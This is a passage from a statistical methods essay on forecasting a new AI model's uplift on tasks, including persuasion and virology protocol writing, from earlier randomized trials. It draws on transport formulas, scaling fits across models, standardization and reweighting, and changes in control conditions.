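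That second figure is right only if people who move to B do as well with it as the people who chose it first, and they may not. If B's early users were more skilled and would have succeeded 35% of the time with A, then B raised their success rate by 5 percentage points, not the 20 that a simple comparison suggests. To isolate one version's effect, VanderWeele and Hernan require that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the version each person uses is unrelated to how well they would do. Randomly assigning people to models guarantees this, but it may not hold when people choose their own.

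Whether a mixture of versions is a problem depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know the average effect of surgery at that hospital. A government studying the effect of public access to chatbots likewise needs an average effect, because it cannot choose which chatbot people use. But a company deciding whether to release a successor model needs to know the effect of that particular model.

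Researchers can also use a trial with several models to estimate results for mixes of models that never occurred. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a study of what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least half an hour a day. In one version, people who already did so kept their habits and everyone else moved to exactly 30 minutes. The equivalent for uplift is to estimate how the treatment arm would have done if everyone had used the best model available. Researchers keep the results of people who used that model, and use them to predict the results of other participants with the same characteristics. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, this would mean predicting the results of 89% of participants from the 11% who tried Claude Opus 4.

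Changing the model halfway through a trial also creates versions of the treatment. If everyone started together, no participant used only the new model. If people joined at different times, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each version by comparing early treated participants with early controls and late ones with late controls. This works only if the trial kept assigning people to both arms throughout.

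The control condition also has versions. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can beat the control on average even when the best version of the control, which few people got, beats some versions of the treatment. For example, a novice with very good instructional videos might do better than one with a weak chatbot.

### Where the old trial has no data

In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim remark that the analysis of compound treatments is a special case of their transport theory. In the uplift diagram, the version takes the place of advice quality, as a variable between access and outcome, and the selection node points to it. With $C$ for the recorded characteristics that affect both the choice of version and the outcome, the transport formula is

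$$P^*(y \mid do(1)) = \sum_{c,k} P(y \mid do(1), k, c)\,P^*(k \mid do(1), c)\,P^*(c)$$

The old trial provides the success rate with each version, and the new setting provides the new mix of versions. This works well when market shares change. It fails for a new model because the formula needs a success rate for a version that nobody in the trial used, which violates the positivity condition.

So the analyst has to relate the successor to models that people did use. One way is to place every model on a scale of capability and assume that the effect changes smoothly along it. (The bounds described earlier need only an ordering of the models.) To learn how the effect changes, the analyst needs an experiment that includes many models at once.

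### Merali's two experiments

In a 2024 experiment, the economist Ali Merali recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali assigned each translator one of 13 language models or none, and the group completed 1,800 tasks. Translators with a model took 31% less time than those without one. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, cut completion time by 12.3% and raised grades by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

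Translators who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%. A slope, like a single effect, therefore depends on the population studied.

The 2025 experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, described earlier, used the same design. Its headline figure, an 8% cut in task time per year of model progress (measured by release date), is less reliable than it looks because Merali included the control group in the calculation and gave it a release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If all 13 models were equally useful and each saved 20% of people's time, a line drawn through the control group at month zero and the models in later months would still slope downward, which would look like progress between models.

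The grades are weak evidence that this matters. On the tasks that needed no outside tools, grades rose by about 0.38 points per year of release date when the control group was included. Among AI users alone, grades did not rise with compute. Because one calculation uses release date and the other uses compute, and their samples also differ, they don't establish how much of the 8% is real.

When Merali left out the control group and compared models by compute, each tenfold increase in compute saved about 6% of people's time. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 16% less time to 6% more. Merali also attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The algorithm share is what remains after subtracting the uncertain compute estimate from the 8% yearly gain, so it is at least as uncertain.

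The experiment also compared ordinary analytical tasks with "agentic" ones, which required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Task time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on the analytical tasks and by 4.8% on the agentic ones, and the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the figures are nearly equal, at about 10.5% and 9.6%. The evidence is stronger that AI of any generation helped less with agentic work, since it raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by $1.58 on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones. Participants had text-only chatbots, so this result is weak evidence about current agents that operate the tools themselves.

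### Persuasion across many models

Translation and consulting are not dangerous, but persuasion is closer to the concerns of safety policies, and leading AI companies' early preparedness frameworks included plans to evaluate and forecast it. Persuasion is also cheap to test, because the outcome is a change in someone's stated opinion, which researchers can measure within minutes. They have therefore tested far more models than anyone could in a wet lab.

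In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and showed the messages to 25,982 people. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Multiplying a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by ten added about 2.9 points. Because each further gain of that amount required another tenfold increase in size, the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

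A year later, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations instead of written messages. Its three experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, included 17 base models that spanned more than four orders of magnitude in compute.

| Models in the calculation | Change in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
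| All | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers tuned identically | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models tuned by their developers | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The last row matters most for predicting a successor, because people use models that their developers have tuned, and the slope for those models could be zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to have used the same training compute, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the 3.2 points that the line for all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

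Other work also finds differences that size doesn't explain. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least, and that the ranking was mostly consistent across two issues. In a second study, the researchers added models released just after the first study began. These newer models beat real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

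### Fitting a line and predicting the successor

The 2025 persuasion analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good template for uplift studies. They estimated each model's effect relative to the control group, then fitted a line to those effects against the logarithm of compute. A flexible curve did not predict held-out results better than the line.

In symbols, let $\theta_m$ be the effect of model $m$ and $x_m$ its position on the scale. The line is

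$$\theta_m = \alpha + \beta x_m + u_m$$

where $u_m$ is the amount by which the model departs from the line for reasons the scale misses, such as its developer's tuning. Call the typical size of these departures $\tau$. The prediction for a successor is $\alpha + \beta x_{\text{new}}$. Even if each of the $M$ models had an unlimited number of users, so that every $\theta_m$ were known exactly, the variance of the prediction error would be

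$$\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{(x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_m (x_m - \bar{x})^2}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average position of the tested models. The 1 stands for the successor's own departure from the line. The next term reflects uncertainty about the line's height. The last reflects uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the successor's distance from the middle of the tested range.

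In an invented example, the tested models are evenly spaced over four tenfold steps in compute, and the successor is one step beyond the largest. Uplift averages 12 points across the tested models and rises by 4 points per step, and $\tau$ is 3 points. The successor is three steps above the midpoint of the tested range, so its predicted uplift is 12 + 3 × 4 = 24 points.

| Models tested | Typical prediction error | 95% range for the successor |
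|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 points | 10 to 38 points |
| 13 | 3.7 points | 16 to 32 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 18 to 30 points |

The range for five models is especially wide because so few models also give a poor estimate of $\tau$. More participants would not narrow it, since the table already assumes an unlimited number. If each of the five effects had a sampling error of 3 points, the typical prediction error would be 5.4 points, and an unlimited number of participants would reduce it only to 4.3. Two models give no information about $\tau$ because a line fits them perfectly, and one model, which is what most uplift studies have, is not enough to fit a line.

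An analysis can hide this problem by counting people instead of models. Merali's compute calculation treats the 316 results from AI users as separate pieces of evidence about the slope, although a model's peculiarities affect the results of everyone who used it. If models scatter around the line, the true uncertainty is larger than the reported uncertainty. Models from one company may also share peculiarities, in which case 13 models from four companies provide less evidence than 13 independent models would.

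Having too few tasks can also limit how precisely a study estimates the slope. The 2024 persuasion experiment had nearly 26,000 participants, but the range for its slope was still wide, from 0.65 to 1.87 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size. Most of that uncertainty seems to come from having only ten issues, because the slope varied considerably between issues. An uplift study with many models but one laboratory task would estimate the slope for that task, and the slope for another task might be different.

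### How the line can break

A frontier successor is by definition beyond the tested models, so any prediction for it is an extrapolation, and the shape of the curve matters more than it does within the tested range. The 2024 translation paper extrapolates from models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations to models trained with $10^{30}$, which is five tenfold steps. If each step removes 12.3% of the original time, five steps remove 62% of it, and nine would remove more than all of it. If each step instead removes 12.3% of the remaining time, five steps remove 48% of the original time. Both curves could fit the tested models about equally well.

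Thresholds are a particular danger for tasks with many steps. Suppose a project needs ten steps to go right, and a user's chance of success on each step is 50%, 60% and 70% with three successive generations of models. The chance of completing the whole project is then 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%. A line fitted to those three project figures predicts 3.9% for the next generation and 5.3% for the one after. If success on each step keeps rising by ten points, the real figures will be 10.7% and 34.9%. An analyst who fitted the line to single steps and multiplied afterwards would predict these figures correctly, provided success on one step doesn't depend on success on another.

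Ceilings cause errors in the opposite direction. No success rate can exceed 100%, and the user may impose a lower ceiling, as in Merali's flat quality scores. Hackenburg and colleagues argued in 2024 that the persuasiveness of written messages was close to a ceiling, because larger models had mainly been better at staying coherent and on topic, and the best models already did this perfectly.

That argument may have been right about messages, but it would have been a poor guide to AI persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The old curve did not describe this new way of using models. An agent that orders supplies or operates equipment would be a similarly new use of models in the laboratory, and data on chatbots could not show how much it would change uplift.

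### Compute, release date or benchmark score

Compute is the most natural scale when developers train all the models in the same way, as the identically tuned models show. It is less well suited to commercial models. Companies often keep their compute figures secret, so researchers rely on outside estimates, such as the one for GPT-4.5 in the persuasion work, which is based on remarks by industry insiders. Compute also doesn't reflect later tuning, which accounts for the whole difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

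A model's release date is public, and it reflects tuning and algorithms as well as compute. But a company may release a small, cheap model after a large one, and ranking them by date would then get the order wrong. Using dates also assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which is part of what someone assessing a successor wants to find out.

An index that combines several benchmarks measures the finished model, including its tuning, so it is probably the best of the three scales for a successor that already exists. It cannot be used for a model that nobody has trained yet, and it shares the weaknesses of benchmarks as surrogates, described earlier. An analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results, because with 13 models and three candidate scales, one will often fit well by luck.

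None of these slopes is the causal effect of scale. The studies randomly assign people to models, so each model's effect is causal, but nobody randomly assigned compute to models. Larger models also tend to be newer and to come from richer companies. Predictions from the slopes can still be accurate as long as those traits continue to go together, but they go wrong when a company breaks the pattern, for example by tuning a small model unusually well.

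### Describing a model by a few features

A scale more closely connected to the outcome might be more reliable. For persuasion, one candidate is the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, this number explained 75% of the variation in persuasion among developer-tuned models, where compute had shown no reliable slope.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with six newer models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of champion debaters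 who had been coached against it.

This gives some support to describing a model by one number, though the limit changed message length and speed along with the claims. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found no overall advantage from instructing models to use information, whereas the same kind of instruction had made models 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did in the 2025 experiments.

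In *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, Ben-Michael and Branson (October 2026) set out what such a description requires. They study experiments that show people texts, images or videos to measure the effect of one attribute, such as profanity. In one of their examples, each participant watched one of four videos of a crime, which differed in the race of the people shown. Even with many participants, four videos may not represent crimes in general, just as four AI models may not represent AI models in general.

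Their method describes each treatment $x$ by the attribute of interest, $a(x)$, which is 0 or 1, and a list of other features, $\phi(x)$. They define the effect as

$$\tau(P^*) = E_{P^*}\big[\mu(1,\phi) - \mu(0,\phi)\big]$$

where $\mu(a,\phi)$ is the average outcome for treatments with that attribute and those features, and $P^*$ is a target distribution of features that the researcher has to choose. (This $\tau$ is an effect, unlike the one in the prediction formula.) For an AI model, $a$ might be whether it checks the user's photographs, and $\phi$ might include how often it is correct and how long its answers are. The target distribution would then be the successor's features.

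The method requires random assignment of treatments, consistency for each individual treatment, and no effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome. It also requires overlap, meaning that for the feature values in the target, the experiment must include treatments both with and without the attribute. Overlap fails if $\phi$ describes every detail of a treatment, because no two treatments would share the same features and there would be nothing to compare. But if $\phi$ contains too little, the attribute's estimated effect will include the effects of other things that accompany it.

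Ben-Michael and Branson can ease the dilemma by generating thousands of texts or images and selecting those that differ mainly in the attribute. Researchers can't generate thousands of frontier models, but they can make several versions of one model by changing its instructions or removing a tool, as the persuasion researchers did when they slowed theirs down. An uplift study could randomize people between a model with and without image analysis, or between its normal answers and shortened ones, to learn how each feature affects success. These versions will mostly be weaker than the original. If the successor makes 60 claims in a conversation and no tested version made more than 37, the experiment still has no data where the prediction is needed.

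## Adjusting for different users and a stronger control group

The successor's uplift depends on the model itself, who uses it, and what those people could do without it. The last two have usually changed since the old trial. Medical researchers also have to account for differences between people whenever they apply a trial's result to patients who did not take part, and they have standard methods for doing so.

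### Three ways to change the mix of people

Suppose an old trial found that access to a model raised success by 2 percentage points among people with no laboratory training and by 15 points among people with some. These figures are invented. In the trial, 80% of participants had no training, so the average uplift was

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 15 = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

If only 40% of the people who matter to the decision are untrained, the same two effects give

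$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 15 = 9.8 \text{ points}$$

Uplift more than doubles even though the model is the same and each kind of person responds as before. Training is an effect modifier here, meaning that the size of the effect varies with it.

This calculation is standardization. With $W$ for the recorded characteristics, $X$ for access and a star for the target population, the general formula is

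$$U^* = \sum_w P^*(w)\,\big\{E[Y \mid X=1, W=w] - E[Y \mid X=0, W=w]\big\}$$

This is the formula from the selection diagram for the case where only the users differed. When $W$ includes several characteristics, a trial has too few people with each combination of them, so analysts fit a regression in each arm, predict the outcome for everyone in a sample from the target population, and average the predictions. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) compares this approach with two others. All three need the target sample's characteristics but not its outcomes.

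The second approach gives each trial participant a weight. Imagine putting 100 trial participants and 100 people from the target population in one list. The list has 80 untrained people from the trial and 40 from the target, so the odds that an untrained person belongs to the target are 40 to 80, or 0.5. For trained people, the odds are 60 to 20, or 3. These odds are the weights, and the estimated success rate in arm $x$ is

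$$\hat\mu_{\text{weighted}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{arm } x} o(W_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{arm } x} o(W_i)}, \qquad o(w) = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid w)}{P(\text{trial} \mid w)}$$

After weighting, the trial counts as 40 untrained people and 60 trained ones, and uplift is again 9.8 points. But the 20 trained people now account for 60% of the estimate. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the 100-person trial is only as precise as a trial of 50.

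Heavier weighting increases the variance of the estimate. In one simulation by Dahabreh and colleagues, with 200 trial participants who differed strongly from the target, the unadjusted trial result was off by 0.77 on average, while no adjusted estimate was off by more than 0.06. The regression estimate had a variance of 0.08, and the weighted estimate had a variance of 1.13. The weighted estimate's variance rose to 4.45 when it was not divided by the sum of the weights, so they advise against omitting that step.

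A doubly robust estimator combines the regression and the weights:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}(x) = \frac{1}{n^*}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} g_x(W_j) + \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{arm } x} o(W_i)\,\{Y_i - g_x(W_i)\}}{\sum_{i \in \text{arm } x} o(W_i)}$$

Here $g_x$ is the regression's prediction for arm $x$ and $n^*$ is the size of the target sample. The first term is ordinary standardization. The second corrects the regression's errors using the weighted participants.

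Suppose an analyst forgets to include training in the regression, which then predicts an uplift of 4.6 points for everybody. That is 2.6 points too high for untrained people and 10.4 too low for trained ones. With the right weights, the estimate becomes

$$4.6 + 0.4 \times (-2.6) + 0.6 \times 10.4 = 9.8$$

and the mistake disappears. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the regression's errors average zero within each group, so the weights have nothing to distort. The analyst therefore needs only one of the two models to be correct. In the simulation, the version of this estimator with normalized weights had a variance of 0.15, much nearer to the regression than to weighting alone. When both models are wrong there is no such protection, and extreme weights can make the result worse than the regression by itself.

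Dahabreh and colleagues also applied the methods to a trial of heart surgery. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery or medical treatment alone, and 1,319 declined randomization. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For patients who had declined, the adjusted estimates of this reduction were between 1.3 and 1.9 points. All the confidence intervals include zero. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, so there was little to adjust for.

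### What has to be the same

Standardization assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics gain equally from access in the study and in the target population:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = w, \text{study}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = w, \text{target}]$$

The adjustment assumes that no unmeasured effect modifier differs between the two user populations. A doubly robust estimator still needs this assumption, because its regression and weights can use only recorded traits.

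*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) points out that the assumption is weaker than the common one that each arm's success rate carries over. Suppose people in the target population have better equipment, which raises their success rate by 5 percentage points with or without AI. The study would give the right uplift for them but underestimate how often they succeed. Estimating the absolute danger therefore requires the stronger assumption. A selection diagram can't show whether the weaker assumption holds, because a selection node doesn't show whether a change cancels out when we subtract one arm's success rate from the other's.

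Testing the assumption requires more than one trial of the same treatment, so that researchers can check whether people with the same characteristics gained the same amount in each. If they didn't, some unrecorded trait or condition probably differs between the trials. For uplift, this check works only if the trials used the same model.

The other main assumption is overlap. A trial that enrolled only novices contains no information about how much a trained biologist would gain, so reweighting its participants cannot estimate that gain. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from novices. Dahabreh and colleagues advise restricting the target sample to people whom the trial would have accepted, which narrows the question to one the trial can answer. Analysts sometimes cut off the largest weights instead, but this also changes the population that the estimate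 describes, and the new population is harder to define.

Several trials together can supply overlap that none has alone. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* gives the example of two trials of the same blood pressure drugs, one in mild cases and one in severe cases, which together cover a population with both. An uplift trial in novices and another in graduate students could similarly cover a mixed population if both used the same model and task. An ordinary meta-analysis of the two would not be enough, because it weights each trial by its precision, so its average may not describe any population of interest.

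### How much adjustment explains in practice

When many teams have run the same experiment, researchers can test how well adjustment works by predicting one site's result from another's. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, did this with data from two large projects in which laboratories repeated psychology experiments, covering 680 studies at 65 sites. They adjusted for demographic traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The resulting 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time. Some did worse than intervals with no adjustment, because the analysis assumed that no other differences between sites remained. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

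They found a use for the recorded traits anyway. Sites that differed more in recorded ways also tended to differ more in unrecorded ways, as long as both differences were on a standardized scale. For $L$ recorded traits, the measure of recorded difference is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\text{mean}^*_\ell - \text{mean}_\ell}{\text{sd}_\ell}\right)^2}$$

and the proposed range is the adjusted estimate plus or minus $t \times s$, where $s$ is the spread in individual results that the recorded traits leave unexplained. In most cases these ranges reached the intended 95% coverage, and they were much narrower than worst-case bounds. The reasoning is that when many small accidents separate two sites, they should disturb recorded and unrecorded traits by similar amounts.

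For uplift, this range may be too wide to be useful. With two equal arms, $s$ comes from scoring each treated participant as twice their outcome and each control as minus twice theirs, so that the average score equals the uplift. In the earlier advice example, 22.5% of participants succeeded with the source model and 15.5% without it, so $s$ is about 0.87 if the recorded traits explain little. A typical difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the populations then gives a range of 17 percentage points either side of the 7-point uplift.

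Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes a more worrying case, because the data were so good. Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. American utilities tested the reports in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

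| | Saving in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Prediction by regression | 1.92% |
| Prediction by weighting | 1.67% |
| Actual average at the later sites | 1.26% |

The regression adjusted in the wrong direction. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, and such homes save more, so the adjustment raised the prediction by about 0.24 points. But other differences made savings larger at the early sites. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users and expanded later to households with less to save.

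Sites that started a year later had savings 0.173 points smaller on average, and the characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of this decline. At least part of the trend therefore came from who was receiving the reports, though comparing the trials by date alone could suggest that the reports were becoming less effective. Changes in who takes part could also create a false trend across a series of uplift trials, in either direction. In METR's second developer trial, for instance, the people with the most to gain seem not to have taken part.

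The old trial can still be useful. Allcott found that experiments at other sites predicted a site's effect more accurately than non-experimental data from the site itself. If the same holds for AI, an imperfectly matched trial may give a better estimate of the successor's uplift than usage records from people who chose that model.

### Volunteers in place of malicious actors

In studies of dangerous tasks, the target population is people who would misuse the model. Researchers have no sample of them, so they recruit law-abiding volunteers instead. Jin and colleagues warn that their range is unsuitable when the recruitment strategy changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. The difference between volunteers and malicious actors is surely larger, and it doesn't result from many small random changes.

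An analyst can still work out the answer for every population that might be realistic. If a share $q$ of malicious actors have some training, the earlier example gives

$$U(q) = 2 + 13q$$

Uplift is then 3.3 points if 10% of them are trained, 8.5 points if half are, and 13.7 points if 90% are. If a company has decided to add safeguards when uplift reaches 10 points, it would add them when the trained share is at least 8/13, or about 62%. Someone who studies past attacks may well have an opinion on whether most people who attempt one have laboratory training, which is easier to argue about than whether volunteers are "representative".

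Malicious actors probably also differ from volunteers with the same training. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* handles such differences with an extra term, $u$, for how much more or less the target population gains:

$$U(q) = 2 + 13q + u$$

The trained share needed to reach the threshold is 38% if $u$ is 3 points and 85% if $u$ is minus 3 points.

The sign of $u$ is not obvious. A malicious actor may work for months and try harder to get round safeguards, and someone who cannot ask a colleague for help may have more use for a chatbot. But such people may avoid commercial products that keep records of conversations, and a well-funded group can hire an expert. None of this applies to a paid volunteer in a supervised laboratory. The analysis can show which values of $q$ and $u$ would change the decision, but the values must come from other sources.

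The average may also be the wrong summary. If $N_w$ people of type $w$ attempt the task, the expected number of extra successes is

$$\sum_w N_w\,\big\{E[Y(1) \mid w] - E[Y(0) \mid w]\big\}$$

With 1,000 untrained people and 10 trained ones, the model would add 20 successes in the first group and 1.5 in the second, even though each trained person gains far more. A helpful model might also lead more people to attempt the task. A trial that asks all its participants to attempt it cannot measure this increase, so an estimate of uplift can leave out part of the model's effect on the number of successes.

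### Skill with AI grows at the same time

People's training in biology changes slowly, but their skill with AI can change a lot between one model and the next. A trial of the source model in 2025 and a trial of the successor in 2027 would differ in both the model and the users' experience with AI, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of both differences to the model.

The advice example shows how the two adjustments combine. Suppose the source model gives correct advice to 40% of people who are new to AI and 70% of experienced users, while the successor gives it to 75% of new users and 90% of experienced ones. As before, 30% of the control group get correct advice, and correct advice raises success from 5% to 40%. A third of participants in the old trial were experienced, but two years later two thirds of users are.

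| Uplift | One third experienced | Two thirds experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7 points | 10.5 points |
| Successor | 17.5 points | 19.25 points |

The source model's uplift rises from 7 points to 10.5 when the old trial is standardized to today's more experienced users, even though the model hasn't changed. This is the old model's current effect, not the successor's. To estimate the successor's uplift among today's users, which is 19.25 points, the analyst also needs a bridging study that records how experienced its participants are. Uplift rises by 12.25 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right, but no single share of that rise can be attributed to experience, because experience adds 3.5 points with the source model and only 1.75 with the successor, which is easier to use.

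Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, set out what it takes to predict an effect at a later date. Their example is whether restrictions that reduced COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 would work equally well in a second wave. By then people's behavior had changed, partly because of the first restrictions. Similarly, people's skill with AI comes partly from using earlier models. With $A$ for experience and $t^*$ for the later date, the prediction for each arm is

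$$E[Y_{t^*}(x)] = \sum_a E[Y_t \mid X = x, A = a]\,P_{t^*}(a)$$

This is standardization again, except that the analyst cannot yet observe $P_{t^*}(a)$, the mix of experience at the later date. The analyst can assume a few scenarios for the mix, but Forastiere and colleagues note that this does not really forecast an effect, because it estimates what would happen if someone introduced the treatment and also created the assumed circumstances. The analyst can instead forecast the mix from how it has changed so far, assuming that it will keep changing in the same way. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a popular new product could bring in millions of beginners within weeks or make years of practice at writing prompts irrelevant.

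Overlap is a problem here too, because nobody in a 2025 trial had spent two years working with the agents of 2025 and 2026. The old data therefore contain no success rate for such people. Scenarios are a reasonable way to handle a moderate shift from beginners to experienced users, but estimating success rates for people with a new kind of experience requires new participants.

### When the control group gets better tools

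Control participants in a later trial would have better search engines and could run open models on their own computers. In the advice example, suppose that correct advice now reaches 45% of the control group instead of 30%. Their success rate rises from 15.5% to

$$0.45 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.2075$$

The successor's users still succeed 33% of the time, so its uplift falls from 17.5 points to 12.25. If the control group had an open model that gave correct advice 70% of the time, they would succeed 29.5% of the time and uplift would be 3.5 points. (The example assumes that better free tools do not also help the successor's users, who already get correct advice 80% of the time.)

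The right control condition depends on the question. A company deciding whether releasing another model would add to the danger should compare that model with what people can already get, so 12.25 or 3.5 points may be the right figure. Researchers measuring how much AI has changed what novices can do need a fixed baseline from before the tools improved, as in OpenAI's threshold, so 17.5 points is closer to the answer. Someone planning defenses against misuse needs the 33% figure.

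Comparing each new model only with current tools can miss an increase that builds up over several releases. Suppose successive models give correct advice 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and each is freely available by the time the next comes out. Every release after the first adds 3.5 points to success. A company that acts only when a model adds 5 points would not act on any of these later releases, although together they would raise success by 10.5 points.

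Updating the control group is easier than updating the treatment arm, because researchers can score the advice people find with today's free tools before the successor exists. Recreating an earlier baseline is harder, because the search engines of 2021 have changed and participants can't forget what they have since learned about AI. An old trial's control arm may therefore stay useful long after its source model is gone, as a record of what people could do with the tools of that time.

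### Carrying over a difference or a ratio

Sometimes an analyst has only a published result and a new control group's success rate. Suppose an old trial found that access to a model raised success from 10% to 20%, and that 40% of a more skilled population would succeed without the model. The predicted success rate with access depends on what the analyst holds constant.

| What stays the same | Predicted success with access | Uplift |
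|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates (10 points) | 50% | 10 points |
| Ratio of success rates (2) | 80% | 40 points |
| Ratio of failure rates (0.89) | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| Odds ratio (2.25) | 60% | 20 points |

The odds are the number of successes per failure, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two arms. All four describe the old trial equally well, but the uplifts they predict differ by a factor of six. If 60% of the control group succeeded, doubling would predict that 120% of people succeed.

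Choosing a row means making a claim about how the model helps. The ratio of success rates stays constant across people if the model improves one step of a task and people differ only in another step. For example, if access doubles the chance of a good plan and people differ only in manual skill, access doubles everyone's chance of success.

The ratio of failure rates fits a different case, in which the model prevents the same fraction of failures in any population and never causes one. In the example, it prevents one in nine failures, which is 10 out of 90 in the old population and 6.7 out of 60 in the new one. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) illustrate this pattern with Russian roulette in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. Every player has a one-in-six chance of dying from the game, but it can only add a death among people who would otherwise have survived. The share of survivors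 therefore falls by a sixth in any population, while the difference in death rates shrinks as more people die of other causes.

Colnet and colleagues generally favor the difference because it requires adjusting only for traits that change the effect. The other measures usually require adjusting for every trait that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. The difference loses this advantage in the roulette case, where anything that raises success without the model also shrinks the difference. Another drawback of the odds ratio is that its value for a whole population may not lie between the values for its subgroups. In one of their examples, the odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men but 0.26 for everyone together.

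In other fields, ratios sometimes vary less between groups than differences do. Colnet and colleagues describe a blood pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in both higher-risk and lower-risk patients, a drop of 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Allcott's electricity savings also varied less between sites as percentages than in kilowatt-hours. Laboratory uplift has had too few trials to show whether the ratio or the difference is steadier. It is therefore safer to estimate each arm's success rate for each kind of person, average those rates over the target population, and only then calculate the difference or ratio. The advice example shows why, since better search tools changed both the difference and the ratio, which fell from 2.1 to 1.6.

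An analyst who has both success rates can report either their difference or their ratio, depending on the question. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try, which is what matters for the amount of harm. The ratio is better suited to questions of responsibility. If the model never prevents a success, a ratio of 1.6 means that about 37% of its successful users would have failed without it.

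## What repeated trials show and how developers use earlier results

When researchers repeat an uplift trial with a newer model, they can check how well the first trial would have predicted the new result. They have rarely repeated one closely enough to do this. The best cases so far are a virology exercise that Anthropic ran with three of its models and METR's two trials of software developers.

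### Three models and one virology task

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the testing and safety documents it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. None had worked on biological weapons or defense. They had 16 hours each and did no laboratory work. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

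| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11 people. The other two models shared a control group of six people who had only the internet. Anthropic does not state whether those groups worked at the same time, or whether participants were assigned to models at random.

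Forecasts based on the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results would have overestimated the number of failures for Mythos Preview. Assuming no change since Opus 4.6 gives 6.6 failures, which is 2.3 too many. The older Opus 4.5 result would have been closer, at 1.3 too many. Extending a straight line through the two results gives 7.6, the least accurate of the three forecasts, because failures had risen between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

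That rise also goes against the assumption that a newer model is at least as useful as the one before. The evidence is weak, since the Opus 4.6 group had one day less and, with ten people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance. But anyone who had used the Opus 4.5 trial as a lower bound on the usefulness of Opus 4.6 would have seen the next trial's result fall below that bound.

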